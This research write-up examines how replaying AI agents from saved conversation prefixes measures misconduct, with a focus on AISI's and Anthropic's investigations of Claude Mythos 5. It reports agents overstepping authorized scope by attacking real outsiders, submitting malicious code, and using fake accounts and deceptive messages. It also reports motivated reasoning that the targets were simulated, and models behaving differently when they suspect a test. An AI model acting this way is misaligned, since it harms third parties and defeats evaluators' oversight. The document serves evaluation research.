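Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice when someone else has written part of their output. They used harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. Then they inserted an argument for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its text.

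Claude Opus 4.5 recognized inserted text in 9 to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and never denied writing text that it had written. With the most revealing prompts, it recognized 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

A model can also resist inserted text without identifying it. When the researchers invented an earlier turn, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still saying the turn was its own. When they wrote the start of its answer, it recognized the insertion but went along with it in 28% of cases.

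Whether a model detected inserted reasoning depended mainly on the style of the text. When another model rephrased the reasoning, Anthropic's models flagged it much more often but resisted it about as much as before. Content mattered most for resistance. The odds that a model resisted were 6.5 to 32 times as high, varying by model, when the text contradicted its preference as when the text agreed with it.

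In the shop example, inserting an email in which the agent bluffs could push the agent back toward honesty, even if it never remarks on the email. The measured rate of bluffing would then be too low for an agent that had started bluffing on its own.

None of this should matter when the same model continues its own unedited prefix, but software can alter a history unintentionally. When Inspect reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2, it added formatting tags that were visible only in the raw API requests. Opus 4.5 cited those tags as a clue to who had written the messages, and its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed them. Investigators should therefore compare the raw requests in a replay with those in the log, including the parts that a transcript viewer hides.

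### Continuing misconduct from a supplied prefix

Some safety tests give a model a prefix in which it appears to have already begun misbehaving, and check whether it continues. When Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 about such prefixes, it denied having written 88% of them. This figure may overstate how well the model recognizes text it didn't write, because a well-behaved model might deny any misconduct, including its own. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no comparable misconduct that the model had produced by itself.

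Investigators can use an incident log to build the missing control. They could ask the shop's agent about two versions of the prefix, one with its own lie and one with a similar lie written by another model. If the agent disowns both lies equally often, it is reacting to the lie rather than to who wrote it. Investigators can then compare how often the agent lies again when it continues from each version.

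Anthropic tracks this kind of susceptibility across model versions. An investigator model probes each model in about 4,100 sessions, and one score measures concerning behavior after the investigator has inserted harmful turns written as if the model had produced them. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more susceptible than Opus 5 but less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic had earlier reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6.

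A low score is hard to interpret because the model may be good at stopping misconduct already under way or good at spotting forged turns. Only the first ability would help if the model had started the misconduct itself. The same doubt applies to comparisons between models, such as AISI's finding that Mythos Preview continued sabotage more often than Opus 4.6.

### When the model has changed

The model that responds can change even if the model name stays the same. Fable 5.1 has safety classifiers that can hand a conversation over to an older model. In Anthropic's tests, the handovers went to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, depending on the subject, and made behavior slightly worse on several measures. A log from such a system may contain turns by two models, and a replay may switch models at a different step or not at all. Investigators should record which model wrote each turn.

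Rates can also drift during a single deployment. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. A company that wants to know whether a new version lies less should sample the old version again at the same time, if it is still available, instead of relying on an earlier count.

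Running a newer model from an older model's prefix shows how it responds to a situation that it inherited. It doesn't show whether the newer model would have got into that situation. The newer model's scenario rate depends on the histories that it produces in its own runs. For the shop, the rates of lying after a stand-off might be:

| | From the older model's stand-offs | From the newer model's stand-offs |
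|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 28% |
| Newer model | 10% | 24% |

In the first column, the newer model lies a third as often as the older one, but in stand-offs of its own making it lies only slightly less often. It may have lied less in the older model's stand-offs because their tone differed from its own, or because it didn't have the reasoning behind the older model's actions, which providers often don't pass on to another model. If the newer model also bargains harder and gets into a stand-off in 15% of runs, compared with 4% for the older model, it will lie after a stand-off in 3.6% of runs, three times the older model's 1.2%.

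A replay can also overstate how often a newer model would produce a behavior on its own. If the model is given a planning file that contains a note to mention a cheaper rival, it may follow the note nearly every time, but it might never write such a note itself.

Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly as starting points for its audits, partly because one model's transcripts are unlike what a new model would produce. It is uncertain how much this matters. Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for recent models from a public collection of 2023 and 2024 chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent traffic. But people's requests had also changed over the same period, so the older models' writing may account for little of the difference.

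Test awareness also differs between versions. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, without extended reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's outputs mentioned the possibility of a test 26.5% of the time, compared with 12.7% for an early version of Opus 4.5. Awareness can also change within one training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives rates of 2% for an early checkpoint of a model and 20.6% for a late one.

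A difference in how often two models suspect a test can look like an improvement in behavior. Suppose two versions of the shop's agent both lie in 32% of continuations when they suspect nothing and in 2% when they suspect a test. If the older version is suspicious 5% of the time and the newer one 40%, their measured rates of lying will be about 30% and 20%, and the drop will be due entirely to the newer version's greater suspicion.

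### Why silence about testing proves little

Investigators may not be able to see the text in which a model would mention a test. Souly and colleagues found no mentions from GPT-5, but they couldn't read its reasoning, and it wrote little when calling tools.

A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its visible reasoning. Anthropic took transcripts it had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of Mythos 5.1, and used a tool to translate the model's internal activations into text. In one long conversation, the model was supporting a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody had mentioned graders, but the translation described the exchange as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated." In other transcripts, the translations indicated that the model thought its environment was fake, and it took an unauthorized action anyway. The translations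 are also generated by a model and can be wrong.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can use the 43% to correct a measured rate.

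Models also rarely comment on altered histories. Wang and colleagues replaced single turns in ordinary conversations and tested 14 models. Several could tell the original turns from the replacements when asked, but the models almost never commented on a replacement when continuing the conversation. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted.

Asking the model directly is also a problem because the question introduces the idea. The prompt in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) puts the chance that researchers wrote the start of the model's response at 50% and lists signs to look for. A model that detects the inserted text with this help may not have suspected anything before being asked. Wang and colleagues found that warning models in advance increased both correct detections and false alarms. In the shop, investigators should ask a copy of the agent after the continuation has ended,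 so that the question can't affect the count. They should also ask about the agent's genuine runs, because Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful coding work.

### Checking for a difference

Investigators should first compare the original setting with the replay on how often the agent mentions that it may be in a test. The incident log alone isn't enough, because even if the agent voices suspicion in 20% of real runs, any one log has an 80% chance of containing none. They need a batch of real logs from similar situations, and they need to use the same grader on those logs and the replays. The grader should also distinguish mentioning the possibility of a test from believing it, since the models that Souly and colleagues tested often raised the possibility and later reasoned as though the situation were real.

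If the replay contains more suspicion than the logs, the next step is to compare the rate of lying with and without it. Two hundred continuations from just after the supplier's refusal might divide like this:

| | Continuations | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mentions a test | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| It doesn't, but considers bluffing | 80 | 58 (about 73%) |
| It does neither | 80 | 0 |

The overall rate is 31%. Dropping the 40 continuations in which the agent suspected a test gives 58 out of 160, or 36%, but this may not be the rate for an unsuspecting agent. The agent may have thought of a test only because it was considering a bluff. In that case, without the suspicion, it would have lied in about 73% of those 40 as well, and the overall rate would be about 44%. If the suspicion made no difference, the rate is 31%. An honest report would include the range, 31% to 44%, and the number of suspicious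 continuations.

Automated tools can drop cases in which the model under test says that it is being evaluated, without the investigators noticing. In the software that Souly and colleagues used, the model running the scenario can rewind the conversation when this happens and try a different approach. Looking only at the last branch would understate how much the tested model suspected an evaluation, so they report results for the last branch, for any branch and as an average over all branches.

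To locate the cause, investigators can replay uneventful days, such as the restocking on day 5, and compare the replays with the real logs of those days. If the agent mentions tests in 1% of both, but in 20% of continuations from day 19, the replay's basic set-up is probably not what makes it suspicious. The cause could be the stand-off itself or the simulated supplier, who hardly appears on a quiet day. Investigators can distinguish the two by checking logs of other real stand-offs. If the agent is suspicious in about 20% of those as well, its suspicion is part of how it behaves in a stand-off. If the figure is 3%, investigators should improve the simulated supplier before they trust the count.

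## Investigations that replayed real agent incidents

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. AISI later restarted the agent from just before it submitted the code and sampled hundreds of continuations. AISI and Anthropic published separate assessments of the case on the same day in October. Anthropic had already replayed three incidents of its own.

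The agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a capture-the-flag challenge. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it tried permitted methods first. When those failed, it chose a public software project that it assumed, without properly checking, was connected to the target. It submitted a malicious change and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. An outside developer warned that the code was dangerous, but the agent posted reassurances, called the problem an honest mistake and tried again. It stopped only when it ran out of tokens. The maintainer never approved the change.

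### What the original runs already show

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and reviewed every run, which gives a rough scenario rate before any replay. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs. That is 21%, with an interval from 11% to 35%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the count was 1 of 35, or about 3%, with an interval from 0.5% to 15%. The incident itself belongs in the count, as it would with logs drawn at random.

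The intervals are probably too narrow because the runs weren't independent. AISI found that later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left in public.

The runs also mixed starting conditions. They covered two simulated networks, and some had faulty instructions that put the intended route off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 such runs, a separate count from the nine runs that affected outsiders. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because AISI also saw them in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

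### What AISI restored and what it replaced

AISI (2026) investigated how much a failure of alignment had contributed to the incident. AISI calls a model aligned if it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people set for it.

Järviniemi and colleagues had the full transcript and could read all the reasoning of every model they tested. They cut the log at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change, and summarized everything before it with the process that the original test used for long histories. Each continuation started from this summary and ran for up to 50 turns. Claude Opus 5, with no internet access, simulated the result of every tool call, drawing on the original transcripts where it could. The researchers didn't restore the original machines or reconnect the agent to the internet. Opus 5 also graded the continuations.

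The original summary called the maintainer and others "personas" and described parts of the real world as simulated. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones in every condition, so none of their counts gives the continuation rate from the agent's exact original position. This hardly matters for Mythos 5, which attacked even though the edits removed reasons to attack.

They then added up to 16 clarifications that the agent was on the live public internet, that the maintainer had no real link to the exercise and was outside the authorized targets, or that an attack would affect real people. For each of ten models, they drew 25 continuations at each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 per model. For the intermediate numbers, they chose at random among combinations of clarifications that didn't contradict one another.

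This design can show whether information changes what the agent does, because the rest of the summary stays the same. It is less suited to estimating one overall rate. Models kept attacking in 42% of continuations, but that figure is an average over ten models and nine versions of the summary, a mixture that no deployed agent faces.

### What Mythos 5 did when told that the target was real

The clarifications didn't lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, it kept attacking in all 25 continuations. If the true rate in that condition were below 89%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing attacks in all 25.

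The researchers also stopped at the same point and asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. The clarifications did affect these answers, and after about four of them Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued its task from the same summary, it would still carry out the attack.

A stronger edit had more effect. The researchers added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", in which they described the maintainers as real third parties and instructed the agent to undo what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 continuations (12%, with an interval from 4% to 30%). The researchers point out that such an instruction would usually come from the user or the system prompt, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary of its own work.

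Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. But the question may have led them to that answer by suggesting harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and slight at most for the others.

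Opus 5.5 did not continue the attack in any of 225 continuations, so its average rate over these conditions is probably below about 1.3%. But the researchers think it may have held back partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested.

When models didn't continue the attack, they typically left the earlier actions against the maintainer in place. A continuation could therefore be graded as "not attacking" even though a deceptive message the agent had already posted stayed up.

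### The case for motivated reasoning

When Mythos 5 carried on in the incident, it said that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of argument for that conclusion that they consider plainly invalid, then counted them in the answers of several models. The most common argument was based on a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI planted for the exercise, although many human developers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, but the date was correct.

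Mythos 5 made more of these invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the agent continue with its plan, a pattern they call motivated reasoning.

A skeptic might reply that even an unbiased but careless reasoner would probably show some of that one-sidedness, since the maintainer was real and a sloppy argument is harder to spot when its conclusion is true.

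Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. In the 25 continuations with all 16 clarifications, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, even though the new evidence mostly pointed the other way. Opus 5, reading only the tool results, judged that this evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, was neutral in 6 and supported a link in 1.

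### Continuing an attack and starting one

All these continuations begin with an attack in progress. The summary listed what the agent had done so far and ranked its next steps, which included continuing the attack. To find out whether models would start such an attack on their own, the researchers ran their second test, with 100 invented scenarios. Each began with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge, and no attack on an outsider had begun. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the same kind of testing, done before that model's release.

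| Model | From the incident log | Runs in invented scenarios | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Continued in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Left out of the main analysis because it so often suspected a simulation | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Often continued | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Often continued | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Often continued | 500 | 1% |
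| Mythos 5.1 | Often continued | 300 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Often continued | 500 | 0% |
| Opus 5.5 | Never continued | 300 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 500 runs of its own, yet it often continued an attack that Mythos 5 had started. Part of the gap arises because a continuation in the replay counted as an attack even if the model only made preparations. The log may also have removed obstacles, since its agent already had a working account on the platform. In the invented scenarios, GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical barriers as its reason for stopping. The rest of the gap may come from a tendency to follow whatever plan is already in the history. The replay can't separate these explanations. The last column of the table is more relevant to whether GPT-5.5 would start such an attack itself.

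The 60% figure for Mythos 5 has a margin of error between 4 and 10 percentage points, depending on how similar the five runs of each scenario are.

### Anthropic's replays of its own incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published its investigation of the four incidents in misconfigured tests. To resample three of the incidents, the researchers edited the transcript at a chosen point, sampled one or several turns, and had a model grade whether the agent still took the harmful action.

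The longest analysis concerns the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. The researchers restarted that 1,881-action run at action 58, when the agent was exploring what it could reach and had done no harm, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. From each point they sampled five turns, with added evidence that the environment was real, that it was fake, or with no added evidence.

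At action 67, evidence that the environment was real raised the share of continuations in which the agent said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The evidence barely changed what the agent did. Whichever evidence it saw, it acted outside its test environment in roughly 74 to 89% of continuations from action 58 and about 45% from action 67. If both counts measured the same behavior, the rate should be higher from action 67, which is closer to it. The counts may cover different behaviors, since an agent that is exploring has many small ways to step outside.

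In Anthropic's replay, the agent gave up its original upload route once a tool result explicitly stated that a host was on the public internet. This does not necessarily conflict with AISI's finding that 16 clarifications changed nothing, because the two replays differed in where the information appeared and what the agent had already done. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, before the agent had uploaded anything. AISI's clarifications were scattered through a long summary that also listed the next steps of an attack.

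Another experiment by Anthropic suggests that position matters a great deal. Near points where Mythos 5 took harmful actions, the researchers inserted a user message reminding it that only the systems named in its task were in scope:

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Continuations that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns of the agent's own activity undid most of the reminder's effect. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. An easy way to test whether it also explains AISI's result would be to move the 16 clarifications from the summary into a new user message. If it does, Mythos 5 should then stop far more often.

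Summarizing the history can change a model's answers. Anthropic paused the PyPI run at many points and asked whether the agent's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% soon after the agent committed to its plan, fell to near zero by the middle of the run, and jumped to about 40% after the scaffold summarized the history for the second time. AISI's replays all start from a new summary, so the summary as well as the clarifications may have contributed to the honest answers Mythos 5 gave there.

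The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, wrongly decided that they were a copy of the entire internet, and broke into strangers' systems. It stopped as soon as it realized its mistake. When the researchers resampled the run, the model went on attacking in most continuations, and they concluded that the stop may have been luck. The log alone made the model seem more likely to stop than the resampled runs did.

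In the original runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model proceeded significantly less often, so the missing information was part of the cause. By contrast, Mythos 5 in the PyPI run mostly disregarded such information unless it was unmistakable.

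These results changed Anthropic's account of the incidents. In July the company had described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. In one comparison, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the PyPI run in isolation and judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run itself, the agent had clearly read the evidence that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

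The company has not looked as closely at the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It found that one later, and the September experiments cover only the other three.

### Where AISI and Anthropic agree and differ

The two organizations agree on what happened. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and newer Claude models much less so. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic considers the case about as serious as the PyPI incident but slightly less of a departure from the task, because the agent had tried permitted methods first.

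AISI and Anthropic also describe the agent's thinking in similar terms. AISI's "motivated reasoning" is close to what Anthropic had called "biased reasoning" in September. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently, because they shared and discussed their findings during the investigations. METR, an independent evaluation organization, is to review both sets of transcripts.

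Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' better behavior, but AISI can't rule out that they were cautious because they recognized a test. In AISI's invented scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. It is therefore unclear from the attack rates whether the newer models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they suspected a test.

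In Anthropic's one piece of evidence from outside the replays, adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training hadn't used. This supports the training explanation because the models being compared differ in a known way. But the test measures reasoning, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the fall in attacks is due to the training.

Models' suspicion that they are in a simulation also makes the company's own re-creation of the PyPI task harder to interpret. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after saying that their environment was simulated, which it was. They might have held back in a real environment, or they might have convinced themselves that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet.

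The accounts also differ on where the bias came from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models whose reasoning arrives at whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect. Anthropic, which did have access, found examples of biased reasoning in training runs, but the behavior didn't become more common as training went on, and the company couldn't identify a single cause. These findings count against the simplest version of AISI's hypothesis, though the bias could already have been present when the training Anthropic examined began.

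### What the replays leave unknown about the field rate

Mythos 5 almost always continued the attack from the checkpoint that AISI chose, but it is unclear how often an agent reaches such a point. The replayed attack came from one of 43 runs. If no other run reached a comparable point, the share of runs that reach one could be anywhere from 0.4% to 12%. Sampling more continuations from the checkpoint wouldn't narrow that range, but fresh runs in a sealed copy of the original test would.

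Even a precise figure would apply only to that test, which had an open internet connection, disabled cyber safeguards and sometimes faulty instructions. AISI no longer allows open internet access by default in its cyber tests. It wrote in August that it couldn't yet say how likely such behavior is in other contexts, and that there was no clear sign of it outside testing. Anthropic considers it unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That judgment is reasonable, but neither organization has counted how often deployed agents face a hard task that they could complete by using someone else's property without permission.

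The results matter even though the agents showed a belief that they were in a simulation, because deployed models sometimes show the same belief. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI, which found it in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's output describes everything around it as unreal.

Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic has released the PyPI transcript, and AISI has published the summary from which its replays start, with every edit marked. The published summary has placeholders for names and other sensitive details, so a replay from it would start from a slightly different prefix. Outsiders would also need the models without their cyber safeguards, which AISI was able to switch off as a trusted testing partner.

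Järviniemi and colleagues list similar incidents with models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic has built a test scenario inspired by one of these incidents, in which OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The scenario doesn't restart the original agent from its own history, so it can't be used to estimate a continuation rate for the original incident.

### The cases compared

| Case | Saved state | Checkpoint | Continuations and result | Main limit |
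|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the software project (AISI) | Full transcript, condensed into an edited summary | Just before the malicious submission | 225 for each of ten models. Mythos 5 continued in all 25 with 16 clarifications, Opus 5.5 in none | The attack was already under way |
| The same, with an order not to attack (AISI) | The same summary, with the order added | The same | 25 for Mythos 5, which continued in 3 | The order stood in a summary instead of a system prompt or user message |
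| Mythos 5 and PyPI (Anthropic) | Transcript with edited tool results | Actions 58 and 67 | Five turns each. The agent left its test environment in 74–89% and about 45%, whatever the evidence | Short continuations with simulated tools |
| Internal research model (Anthropic) | Transcript | Before the agent stood down | It went on attacking in most continuations | Earlier attacks remained in the history |
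| Opus 4.7 and a real company (Anthropic) | Transcript with added clues | Several parts of the run | Attacks fell significantly when clues showed that nobody had authorized them | Shows the effect of the clues, not how often agents get into this position |
| Early Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Transcript | None | Not part of the September experiments | No estimate of recurrence |
| Invented scenarios (AISI) | None, since there was no original run | Start of each scenario, after failed attempts | 200 to 500 runs per model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% | Newer models often suspected a test |
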